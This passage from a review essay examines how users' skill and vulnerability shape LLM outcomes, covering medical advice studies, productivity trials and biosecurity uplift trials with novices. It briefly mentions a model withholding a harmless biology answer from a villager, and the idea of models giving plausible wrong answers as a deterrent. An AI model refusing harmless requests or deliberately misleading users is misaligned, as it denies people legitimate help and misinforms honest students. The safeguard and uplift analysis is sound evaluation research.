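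In the 2026 experiment, most models tended to recommend unnecessary care, and rewriting often made this worse. The 2025 experiment, by contrast, highlighted patients who were wrongly told to stay at home. Someone who writes dramatically can't correct for the effect, because it isn't clear which way the advice will move. Both experiments used older models, and LLMs did much of the rewriting.

Imperfect English seems to affect the quality of replies too. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took real Chinese requests for writing help and had an LLM translate them into English at different levels of fluency. They gave a sample of 5,000 prompts to 34 open-weight models. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their replies, but they tended to mirror the prompts' poor organisation and limited vocabulary.

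Zhou and colleagues scored several aspects of each prompt's fluency from 1 to 4. Each extra point on a single aspect was associated with a reply that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. Making the model ten times larger was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points. A user whose prompts score three points lower on one aspect would therefore get replies that score 0.12 to 0.42 points lower, a loss that could exceed the gain from the larger model.

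One of the stronger effects came from "content", meaning how relevant and well developed the request was. This is arguably part of AI fluency as well as English fluency, since native speakers can also write underdeveloped requests. The LLM judge's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.55). Also, a weaker draft email is usually less dangerous than weaker medical advice.

### Clues in earlier messages

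People also reveal things about themselves without meaning to. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) placed real conversations from 1,396 people before new questions with yes-or-no or numerical answers. Some questions asked whether a symptom called for medical attention, and a doctor had checked that the answer shouldn't depend on the person's demographic characteristics. Llama 3 70B's answers differed significantly between Black and White users on nearly half of the medical questions. Across all the medical questions, the model was more likely to advise Black users to seek care.

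This method avoids invented biographies, but it probably exaggerates how often advice would differ in practice. The researchers chose the medical questions on which each model was least certain, and with about 8,000 conversations even a tiny shift in probability can be statistically significant. People from different groups may also have discussed different subjects, so the earlier topic, as well as the writing style, could have influenced the answer.

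Kearney and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier experiments on dialect. Models did worse at logical and mathematical reasoning when the task was in African American English, and they recommended harsher sentences for defendants whose tweets used it. But researchers found no significant difference in recommendations about where to live or which university to attend.

### One reply, several readers

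Kempermann and colleagues studied how the consequences of a fixed reply differ between people. In their first experiment, described earlier, the judge's safety rating fell from about 5 out of 7 to about 3 when it read the profile of a highly vulnerable user.

One profile described Aisha, an invented 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia. The question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The model recommended eating less, weighing herself once or twice a week and measuring her waist every two weeks. This is ordinary advice for many adults, but the researchers say these habits could trigger a relapse in someone recovering from anorexia. The reply advised people with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional, but only after all the instructions.

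The case for harm is weaker for James, an invented single father who earns $18,000 a year and owes $3,500 on credit cards. He asks what to do with a small inheritance. One step in the reply is to put the money in a savings account while he decides, and the researchers object that his debt costs over 20% a year while savings earn about 4%. But the next step is to pay off expensive debt, and at those rates, leaving $3,500 in savings for a month would cost him about $47. Terms such as "T-bills" and "CD ladders" may be a bigger problem because, according to his profile, James avoids complex platforms, and he might give up before reaching the useful part.

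Some of the drop from 5 to 3 also comes from the scoring instructions, which allowed the informed judge to score one point lower for highly vulnerable users and one point higher for users of low vulnerability. For finance questions answered by GPT-5, the average fell from 5.04 without a profile to 3.22 with the profile of a highly vulnerable user. If the judge always used the full allowance, only about 0.8 of that 1.8-point drop would come from its assessment of the answer. For health questions, slightly more than one point would remain. Repeating the scoring without the allowance would show how much of the drop it caused.

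A low score can also reflect the user's circumstances more than the advice. Almost any financial decision is riskier for someone with no savings, and even an excellent human adviser might not earn a 6 for James. The researchers didn't have advisers answer the same questions, so it isn't clear how much safer the replies could have been. Each level of vulnerability had only three profiles per theme. Aisha's case is convincing without the score, because anyone who knows her history can see what is wrong with the reply.

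### What users say they would disclose

A real user might mention some of these circumstances, so Kempermann and colleagues ran a second experiment. For each theme, such as debt or diet, they asked 100 regular LLM users to rank 14 facts about themselves by how likely they were to mention each one in a question. Ten professionals ranked the same facts by relevance to safe advice. The researchers then added the top one, three or five facts to each question, collected new answers and scored them with and without the full profile.

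Disclosure helped highly vulnerable users, whose scores rose from about 3 to almost 4. The table shows the gap between the two judges' scores for these users when the question contained no personal facts and when it contained the five facts professionals considered most relevant.

| Gap for highly vulnerable users | No facts | Five facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, finance | 1.74 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, finance | 1.88 | 0.71 |
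| GPT-5, finance | 1.86 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, health | 2.22 | 1.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, health | 2.14 | 1.32 |

The researchers conclude that realistic disclosure isn't enough, but the evidence for this is stronger in health, where the remaining gap exceeds one point, than in finance. The finance gap fell by about half or more, to less than the one-point allowance in the informed judge's instructions. The gap also can't easily reach zero, because it appears to count differences in either direction. For GPT-5's finance answers to moderately vulnerable users, it was 0.46 although the two average scores were only 0.14 apart.

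The remaining gap in health could arise because the model is given only five of the profile's 14 facts, and danger may come from a combination of facts, such as illness and having nobody to help. The model may also adapt its advice too little even when it has the relevant facts. The results don't separate these explanations, but an experiment that gave the model the entire profile could.

Choosing the wrong facts doesn't seem to be the explanation, because the two rankings had similar effects. On average, users' top five shared 4.5 facts with the professionals' list for health and 3.75 for finance. People may still leave out symptoms the model needs, as many did in the Oxford trial, because thinking of facts unprompted is much harder than ranking them on a list. "Health status" is also too broad a category to identify which symptom to mention. For questions about diet, users ranked age first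 and health second, so someone like Aisha who disclosed only one fact might say she was 17 and leave out the anorexia. A person ashamed of an illness might not mention it at all.

The professionals agreed closely in their rankings for debt (0.84 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement) but much less for substance use and other risky habits (0.15). A designer who wanted a chatbot to ask for the relevant facts would therefore have good guidance on debt but very little on substance use.

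### Vulnerability is different from skill

Skill affects whether a person gets a good answer and recognises a bad one. Illness, debt and isolation can make a person more vulnerable, which increases the harm a bad answer would do and sometimes makes an answer bad that would be fine for someone else. Low skill and high vulnerability often occur together, since poverty can limit education and access to professional advice, but a person can have either without the other.

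In her profile, Aisha has high technical literacy, and her time online makes her anxiety about her body worse. Teaching her to write better prompts might only get her a more effective diet plan. By contrast, a wealthy beginner who follows poor investment advice may lose money without risking his home. A retired accountant with heavy debts might recognise most bad financial advice but be ruined by one mistake she misses.

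A test therefore needs to measure vulnerability separately from skill. S(u, v) is the chance of a safe outcome for a user with skill u and vulnerability v. A study that compares skilled users in comfortable circumstances with unskilled users in difficulty can't show which difference caused the harm. Recruiting people with similar skill but different circumstances, and the reverse, would help separate the two effects.

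### When tailoring helps and when it patronises

Giving everyone the same reply would remove the unequal treatment in the biography experiments, but it wouldn't protect Aisha. She needs a reply that takes her anorexia into account, because the illness changes which advice is safe. Claude 3 Opus also took the user's background into account when it withheld a biology answer from a villager, but that protected nobody, because living in a village has no bearing on when ovulation occurs.

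Tailoring is riskier when the model has to guess. Suppose that 15% of users have low health literacy, and a model correctly identifies 80% of them from their writing but also mislabels 20% of everyone else. Out of 100 users, it would label 12 people correctly and 17 incorrectly, so most of those it treated as having low literacy would not. Some might be doctors typing in a hurry. (All these figures are invented.)

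The harm from a wrong guess about the user depends on what the model does with it. A doctor loses almost nothing by reading plain words, but leaving out a warning could harm anyone. Xu and colleagues tested this distinction by telling models to keep the medical content the same and adapt only the wording. Average oversimplification fell by about 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6% for Qwen3.6-Plus, barely changed for GPT-5.4 and rose slightly for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These averages cover all users, so they don't measure how much the instruction narrowed the difference between high- and low-literacy wording.

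A model can also ask instead of guessing, though the open-weight models in *Wrong with Confidence* asked for clarification in only about a third of cases where a question lacked necessary information. Asking Aisha about past eating disorders before giving her a diet plan could help if she was willing to answer. Moving the warning from the end of the reply to the start could help her even if she didn't want to answer.

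## Whether AI helps novices or experts more

Beginners may have trouble getting a good answer and recognising a bad one, but they also have the most to gain if AI can do the part of a job that they can't. Economists and management researchers have run many trials to see who benefits most from working with AI. In some, the weakest workers gained most, narrowing the gap with the best. In others, skilled workers gained while everyone else benefited little or did worse. These trials mostly measure speed, quality or income, so using their results to judge safety requires care.

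### A business problem with and without AI

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to 1,174 adults in Argentina with different levels of education. Each participant got an email from an imaginary boss about a struggling business (a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance store) and a report containing text, a figure and a table. They had to write a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. The researchers randomly gave some participants an assistant built on GPT-4.1. The researchers classed people as less educated if they had finished secondary school but completed less than half of any further course.

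The scores below are in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary. Zero is the average score of less educated people working without AI.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score without AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Task score with AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Found the root cause without AI | 49.5% | 64.7% | 15.2 points |
| Found the root cause with AI | 84.1% | 88.1% | 4.0 points |

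With AI, the less educated group gained 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group gained 0.834, which closed about three quarters of the gap between them. The remaining gap of 0.139 could be due to chance. Less educated people with AI also did much better than more educated people without it.

An LLM graded the replies and could have favoured text written by another LLM. But two students graded a tenth of the replies by hand, without knowing who had used AI, and their marks correlated above 0.9 with the LLM's. An estimated 13% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, which would make the measured gains too small.

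The design made the task easier for beginners by giving the assistant the boss's report in advance. So participants couldn't leave out a crucial fact, as many people did in the Oxford medical trial.

### What the chat logs showed

Participants in both groups used the assistant about equally, sending about three messages on average and asking for help with about 61% of the parts of the task. The more educated group gave more detailed instructions on how to reason about the problem, and 21.6% of them deliberately split their request into several steps, compared with 14.1% of the less educated group. The less educated group more often pasted the AI's text in full as their answer (70.2% compared with 60.1%).

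Cruces and colleagues suggest that these differences help explain why a gap remained. This is plausible for the instructions and the planning, which were associated with higher scores, but less convincing for copying. People who pasted the AI's whole text scored slightly higher than those who pasted part of it, and about 0.75 standard deviations higher than those who paraphrased it. These are only correlations, but they suggest that the AI's answer was usually good enough to submit unchanged. Copying did people little harm here, though it would be dangerous with an unreliable answer.

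### What people could do once the AI was gone

Right after the task, the researchers took the assistant away and asked everyone to explain the root cause of the problem and answer two multiple-choice questions about the material. Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. The more educated group's gain of 0.071 could be due to chance. The gap between the two education groups was 0.200 among people who had used AI and 0.300 among those who hadn't, but that difference could also be due to chance.

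The AI did not harm unaided performance on average, but results varied with how people had worked. Among participants who had asked for a lot of help, those who finished quickly and those who took their time submitted about equally good replies (1.97 and 1.88). Without the assistant, the quick group scored 0.07 and the slower group 0.73. Many of the quick users had apparently submitted a good answer without absorbing it, and would probably have been slow to notice a bad one. But participants chose their own pace, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

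The follow-up came minutes later and concerned the same problem, so it can't show whether anyone learned a lasting skill. A call-centre study cited in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) provides some evidence of longer-lasting benefits. Workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during outages than they had before getting the assistant.

### Trials in which weaker workers gained most

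That call-centre study, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, covered 5,172 customer-support agents. Cruces and colleagues report in their review of earlier trials that the assistant raised problems resolved per hour by 15% on average. Novice and lower-skilled agents improved by 30% to 34%, while the most experienced agents improved very little.

Software developers show a similar pattern. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments on 4,867 developers at three companies. Access to a coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26%, though the margin of error is wide (roughly 6% to 46%). According to an MIT Sloan summary, less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more. Part of their larger gain may therefore come from using it more.

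For consultants, the result depended on the task. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 Boston Consulting Group employees with the GPT-4 of spring 2023. About half of them worked on developing and marketing a new shoe, a task the researchers chose because GPT-4 was good at such work. Human graders scored the work an average of 4.4 out of 10 without AI and 5.7 to 5.9 with it. According to Cruces and colleagues, the weaker half of the consultants improved by about 43% and the stronger half by 17%.

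Those two percentages probably exaggerate the levelling. They compare people's scores on the main task, with AI, to their scores on an earlier task, without it. Some people in the weaker half had done worse than usual on the earlier task and would have improved even without AI (regression to the mean).

The same problem may affect a large trial at Alibaba, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The trial ran for four weeks in early 2024 and included 5,940 customer-service agents with less than a year's experience. An AI assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution for each customer's problem, which agents could send, edit or ignore. The researchers estimate that the assistant raised customer ratings by 0.81 points on a five-point scale for the fifth of agents with the worst earlier ratings, and lowered them by 0.28 points for the fifth with the best.

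A comparison with similar agents who had no assistant should remove the effect of luck. But the 0.81-point estimate is about as large as the raw rise in the weakest agents' ratings, from 2.18 to 2.98. If the estimate is right, agents with equally bad earlier ratings and no assistant barely improved, which would be surprising. The direction of the result is still believable, but the true gap between the weakest and strongest agents' gains may be smaller.

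Cruces and colleagues' trial in Argentina compared people by education, which doesn't change from month to month, so regression to the mean can't explain why the gap narrowed. The trial is therefore better evidence that AI narrows gaps than the trials that sorted workers by earlier scores, at least for work that an LLM can do well.

### Trials in which the skilled gained most

Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya and gave some of them an adviser built on GPT-4. Their published article, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. But the AI made businesses that had been doing badly perform nearly 10% worse, while those that had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The figure for each group is uncertain, but the evidence for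 a difference between the groups is stronger.

The two groups of owners asked similar questions and got similar advice. The difference apparently came from which advice they followed. Better prompts would therefore probably not have helped the struggling owners much. They needed to recognize which of several sensible-sounding ideas suited their business.

Records of real programming also suggest that skilled people benefit more. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) found that less experienced programmers adopted AI more. But in the later journal version, which covers more than 160,000 developers, Cruces and colleagues report that the productivity gains went mainly to experienced ones.

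The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result appears to contradict the company experiments. Cui and colleagues analysed experiments in which large companies, whose managers may choose tasks that suit beginners, randomly gave some of their developers access to AI. Daniotti and colleagues followed programmers who chose when to use AI and what to work on. Random assignment makes the company experiments better evidence of the effect of access, but Daniotti and colleagues' records cover a much wider range of people.

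### Why the results differ

*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers an explanation for the split. AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger users when it supplied expertise the weaker users lacked, or when its output was reliably good. The call-centre assistant, for example, had learned from successful agents' conversations and passed their methods on to novices. AI widened the gap or did harm when users had to decide for themselves what to accept.

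A simple model shows how both results can follow from the same process. Let s be the chance that a user would get a task right alone, and q the chance that the AI's suggestion is right. The user accepts a right suggestion with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, and otherwise uses their own answer. The AI changes the result in only two cases. The user can accept a right suggestion when their own answer would have been wrong, or a wrong suggestion when their own answer would have been right. If the user's own chance of being right doesn't depend on whether the AI is right, then

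Gain from AI = q a (1 − s) − (1 − q) b s

When q is close to 1, the first term dominates, and novices gain more because that term is larger for people with a low s. When q is low, the second term matters more, and the result depends largely on b, how often the user accepts a wrong suggestion.

In a hypothetical example, novices get 40% of tasks right alone and accept 90% of wrong suggestions, while experts get 80% right and accept 10% of wrong ones. Both accept every right suggestion. If the AI is right 90% of the time, novices gain 50 percentage points and experts gain 17. If the AI is right only 30% of the time, novices lose 7 points and experts roughly break even. This second pattern is similar to the one in Kenya.

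The model also shows how AI can harm excellent workers. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave the other half of their consultants a business case designed so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion without careful guidance. The crucial details were in interview notes that changed the meaning of a spreadsheet. Of the consultants working without AI, 84% gave the right recommendation, compared with 71% of those using it. If the AI's suggestion was always wrong, about one in six of the consultants who would have been right accepted it. The consultants had more to lose than novices would have, because they were usually right without help.

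Having to choose among suggestions doesn't always widen the gap, though. The Alibaba agents could also ignore the AI, and neither the best nor the worst agents were very selective. The weakest fifth used suggestions in 40.4% of chats where the AI had identified the same type of problem the agent later recorded, and in 37.0% of the others. The strongest fifth used them in 19.7% and 15.5%, respectively. Yet the weakest agents' ratings rose. Accepting suggestions uncritically probably does little harm when most are reasonable and company rules limit what an agent can promise.

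The model also leaves out time and attention. Ni and colleagues think the strongest agents' ratings fell because the assistant disrupted how they worked. These agents spent longer in other customers' chats and replied more slowly, and more customers came back within ten minutes.

### Which kind of skill matters

The trials also define skill differently. Cruces and colleagues compared people by education, the customer-support trials by job performance or experience, and the Kenyan trial by how well their businesses were doing. A person could be skilled by one of these measures and a novice by another. For example, the less educated participants in Argentina had an average of ten years' work experience, and 68% had used AI before.

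Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, tried to separate the effect of subject knowledge from that of skill in using AI. They asked 179 university students, mostly in engineering, to spend at least three hours a day for three days studying how LLMs work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except LLMs. The ChatGPT group scored higher on the final exam (56% against 48%). Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained more from ChatGPT, but skill in using AI did. Students who knew little about the subject gained more than the others only if they had that skill.

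This would help explain why novices gain more in one trial and less in another, but the paper is inconsistent about whether students rated their own AI fluency or the researchers inferred it from their behaviour. Also, 20 students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and 9 dropped out of the group with it, so the students who took the final exam were not quite comparable. The result needs to be repeated in a study that clearly tests AI fluency before it begins.

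Some novices in the ChatGPT group also got a map of which topics to study and in what order. They averaged 45%, compared with 38% for novices without the map, and their scores varied less. Those who were worst at using AI seemed to benefit most from the map. The evidence is statistically weak, but it suggests that a product can supply some of the structure that a fluent user would provide.

Teaching people to write prompts may not be enough. Some of the consultants with GPT-4 also got videos and documents on how to use it well. On the shoe project, they did slightly better than those with GPT-4 alone. On the misleading business case they did worse: 60% gave the right recommendation, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 alone. That difference could be due to chance, but the training didn't protect them. Perhaps it made them more willing to accept GPT-4's suggestions, right or wrong, which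 would raise both a and b.

### Why a larger gain doesn't mean equal safety

Safety depends on how often people still fail when using the AI, not on how much it improved their performance. In the invented example with an AI that is right 90% of the time, novices gained three times as much as experts but still failed on 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for experts.

The trial in Argentina had a similar result. Without AI, less educated people were 1.43 times as likely as more educated people to miss the root cause (50.5% against 35.3%). With AI, they were 1.34 times as likely (15.9% against 11.9%). AI cut failures by about two thirds in both groups, so the gap in percentage points shrank while the relative risk barely changed. Both groups benefited greatly, and the remaining difference could be due to chance, but these failure rates are weaker evidence of equality between the groups than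 the scores, where AI closed three quarters of the gap.

Average quality can also hide rare, serious errors. In another invented example, a benefits office marks its staff's letters out of ten. Without AI, novices write clumsy letters that score 5, and experts' letters score 7. Both groups copy the deadline for appeals from a handbook and never get it wrong. With AI, 3 in every 100 drafts contain a wrong deadline. Experts correct these drafts, but novices send them, and each one sent scores 4. All other letters score 8.

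| | Average score without AI | Average score with AI | Wrong deadlines per 100 letters, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5.00 | 7.88 | 3 |
| Experts | 7.00 | 8.00 | 0 |

The gap in quality falls from 2 points to 0.12, so a productivity study would report that AI had made the two groups almost equal. But 3 in every 100 people who get a novice's letter could now lose their right to appeal, when previously none did. If the graders didn't check the deadlines either, the gap in quality would disappear.

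In the misleading business case, graders who didn't know the right answer scored how clear, coherent and persuasive the recommendations were. The average score rose from 5.9 without AI to 6.9 with GPT-4 and 7.3 with GPT-4 and training, while the share of correct recommendations fell. Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that even a wrong recommendation written with AI scored about 7, compared with 6 for a correct one written without it. Only 105 people gave wrong answers, so this comparison is rough. Still, a manager who judged the work by how well it read would have had little chance of spotting the errors.

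Customer ratings have the same weakness. Across all the agents at Alibaba, the assistant raised ratings slightly but did not detectably change how often customers came back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. Even the weakest agents, whose ratings rose most, showed no significant change in repeat contacts, so agents apparently solved no more problems despite their higher ratings.

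Counting finished work can also mislead. Cui and colleagues found a 26% increase in completed tasks, but a program can count as complete and still contain the kind of silent defect that beginners usually missed in the coding experiment described earlier.

Most productivity trials are also too small to detect rare harm. In the trial by Cruces and colleagues, 244 participants with less education had access to AI. If one in 500 answers contained a disastrous error, there would be about a 61% chance that none of their 244 answers did. If the task itself is harmful, as in the biology trials with novices, a large gain for beginners is dangerous.

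## Misuse by novices: when lack of skill is the protection

A medical chatbot fails its users if they can't put its advice to use. When a user wants to do harm, that same inability protects other people. A novice trying to make a biological weapon might get accurate advice and still fail, because they can't tell it from bad advice or can't do the laboratory work. A system tested with novices can therefore look safe even if it never refuses a request.

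### Two ways an attempt can fail

Either the system's safeguards withhold the help, or the person gets the help and can't put it to use. Let c(u) be the chance that a user at skill level u gets the help they ask for, g(u) the chance that they then succeed, and b(u) the chance that they succeed without it. The chance that the attempt fails is

S(u) = 1 − c(u) g(u) − (1 − c(u)) b(u)

In a hypothetical example, nobody can succeed without an AI system's help. System A has no safeguards, but only 5% of the people who get its help succeed. System B is more capable, and half the people who get its help succeed, but its safeguards block 90% of requests. Attempts fail 95% of the time with both systems. If A's developer makes it as useful as B without adding safeguards, its failure rate drops to 50%. A test that only counted failed attempts would not have revealed this risk.

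Refusal tests measure c, and uplift trials mostly compare g with b. Two trials published in February 2026 gave LLMs to biology novices and got very different results.

### Novices answering written questions

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants worked entirely on a computer ("in silico") on questions and coding tasks from eight benchmarks relevant to biosecurity, and had up to 13 hours for the longest task. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several leading models from mid-2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

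LLMs raised novices' accuracy roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 times as accurate is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

On two sets of questions about viruses and other pathogens, novices with LLMs scored 27.7% and 41.3%, while experts without LLMs scored 22.2% and 31.0%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices could take an hour and a half. On a third set, about basic laboratory techniques, the experts scored higher.

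The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the questions about laboratory techniques, the models scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general benchmark, where novices with LLMs beat even the best model. But a few participants found some of its questions posted online in full, and the researchers ended that part of the study early.

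Part of the gap seems to come from novices overruling the models. Most of them tried to verify what the LLMs told them, and those who deferred more tended to score higher. Checking a model's answers is usually a sign of AI fluency, but it can lower a person's score when the model knows far more than they do. The gap is therefore weak protection, because a novice could close much of it by trusting the model.

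### What the safeguards did

Zhang and colleagues also write that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. That figure is the share of participants whose notes showed no signs of difficulty when LLMs searched them, but the instructions for the notes didn't ask about safeguards directly. The labels also look unreliable, because 24.7% of participants in the condition with LLMs were labeled as having been refused by an LLM, and so were 22.1% in the condition without LLMs, where there was no model to refuse.

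Many of the questions were about ordinary laboratory work, which a model has little reason to refuse. When the researchers gave the long virology task directly to four models, two refused most or all of it. So the study doesn't support its conclusion that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. The rise in accuracy is better evidence that safeguards let through a lot of useful help.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible wrong answers may deter people more than refusals do, since a determined person who is refused knows to look elsewhere. But wrong answers fool only people who can't recognise them, so this would be another protection that works only against the unskilled. It would also mislead honest students.

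### Novices in a laboratory

A novice with a correct written answer still has much to do before an experiment works. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe a randomised trial run by the nonprofit Active Site in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Half came from biological fields, so many lacked laboratory experience more than knowledge of biology.

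The five tasks modelled parts of the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and worked without human guidance. Of the 153 participants, 77 could use LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 could use only the internet.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four did with LLMs (5.2%) and five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so LLMs could have cut the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

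Other measures gave modest signs of a benefit:

| | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-culture task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The LLM group also finished the cell-culture task about six days sooner. After seeing the results, the researchers added a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It put the improvement on a typical task at 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. When they divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the LLM group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the people who reached the later steps had also reached the earlier ones.

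Prior experience with LLMs didn't detectably change how much people benefited, and heavier users didn't succeed significantly more often. Hong and colleagues could test this only on the cell-culture task, because too few people completed the others. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.71 to 2.73, so the study could have missed a sizeable advantage. All participants had received four hours of training in using LLMs, which probably narrowed the differences between them.

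Participants didn't find the LLMs especially helpful. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with LLMs came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that LLMs would have helped.

The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests and replies. In terms of the formula, the trial held c close to 1 and compared g with b. It measured how useful the models were to novices, but it can't show whether a product with its normal safeguards would have stopped anyone.

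### Why the two results differ

The ratio of about 3.5 in the written study is above the laboratory trial's upper limit of 2.62, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The two studies used different tasks and different standards for success.

| | Written study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Work | Questions and coding, up to 13 hours per task | Physical experiments over eight weeks |
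| Success | A correct answer | Three completed laboratory tasks |
| Success rate without LLMs | About 5% | 6.6% |
| Success rate with LLMs | Just over 17% | 5.2% |
| Safety classifiers | Not switched off by the researchers | Off |

An LLM can write an answer, but it can't do the physical laboratory work. It also helps most when the hard part is finding information. In the long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper in advance, and the group with LLMs did no better (53.4%, against 58.2% without). The laboratory trial required much more than finding information.

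Requiring three tasks in a row also makes a benefit harder to detect. Suppose, using invented figures, that people complete each task 40% of the time without LLMs and 48% of the time with them, and that the tasks are independent. The chance of completing all three is then 6.4% without LLMs and 11.1% with them. That is a large relative improvement, but in groups of this size it means about five people against eight or nine, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

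Both studies have smaller samples than their participant totals suggest. In the first study, ten people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, while the other 47 did the coding tasks. The main result of the laboratory trial depends on the nine people who finished.

Neither trial included trained biologists working with LLMs. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, trials with novices leave out the group that AI helps most.

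### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

One explanation for the laboratory result is tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain through practice and can't easily put into words. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. If that is right, better chatbots alone won't help novices much.

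A reanalysis of the Active Site trial, by the nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, challenges this. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked at a DNA-assembly task that began with a choice participants could make entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the LLM group who requested materials asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, so most seemed to have failed at the bench.

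Many of the 56, however, had requested several options, only some of which were right. According to the laboratory notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. If everyone who requested materials had used the right materials and method and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task. This is an upper estimate because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work.

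Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the LLMs had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better. This is evidence that a new trial could find more uplift, though the researchers tested only the newer models' advice and not how novices perform with it.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that relying on laboratory inexperience is a weak security strategy, because the simplest routes to misuse require only basic skills. They draw on the laboratory experience of SecureBio scientists. The Active Site results partly support their argument. More than half of the novices without LLMs completed the cell-culture task, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. But only about 6% of all participants completed the three core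 tasks, so some barrier remained even with a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials.

A low success rate is also poor protection if many people try, because small chances add up just as they do when one user keeps trying. But the trial's 5.2% isn't an estimate of anyone's chance of making a weapon, because participants didn't have to find materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the whole process.

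### Later trials by developers

Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights tested an Amazon model before its release by having 527 non-experts write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Some used only public tools such as web search, some used the model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

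The researchers called the uplift "material" only if the improvement in a score was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological ones showed the least uplift. A model could fall short of this strict standard and still help somewhat.

Good instruction from the model didn't always lead to better plans. Experts rated the model's teaching as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. An evaluator who read only the model's replies would have judged the chemical and radiological cases equally dangerous.

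Amazon responded to the radiological result by training the model further and using a stronger filter, and a repeat test no longer found material uplift. These changes lowered c where g had risen too far above b. The trial can't show whether any plan would have worked, since nobody carried one out. By design, it also excluded people with more than modest training.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a much smaller trial. Twenty participants wrote plans with either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The developer found no significant difference and concluded that Beam gave no material uplift. However, a trial of 20 people could detect only a very large difference. Because all participants used an LLM, the trial also can't show how much either model adds to an internet search.

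The result matters more for Beam than for a model available only through its developer's website, because anyone can download Beam, and Reflection AI can't recall it or force users to keep its safeguards. If users later learn to get more out of the model, the protection from their lack of skill will weaken. Reflection AI's own laboratory trials were still at an early stage, and neither its report nor Amazon's repeats the Active Site trial with a newer model.

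### How the protection could fade

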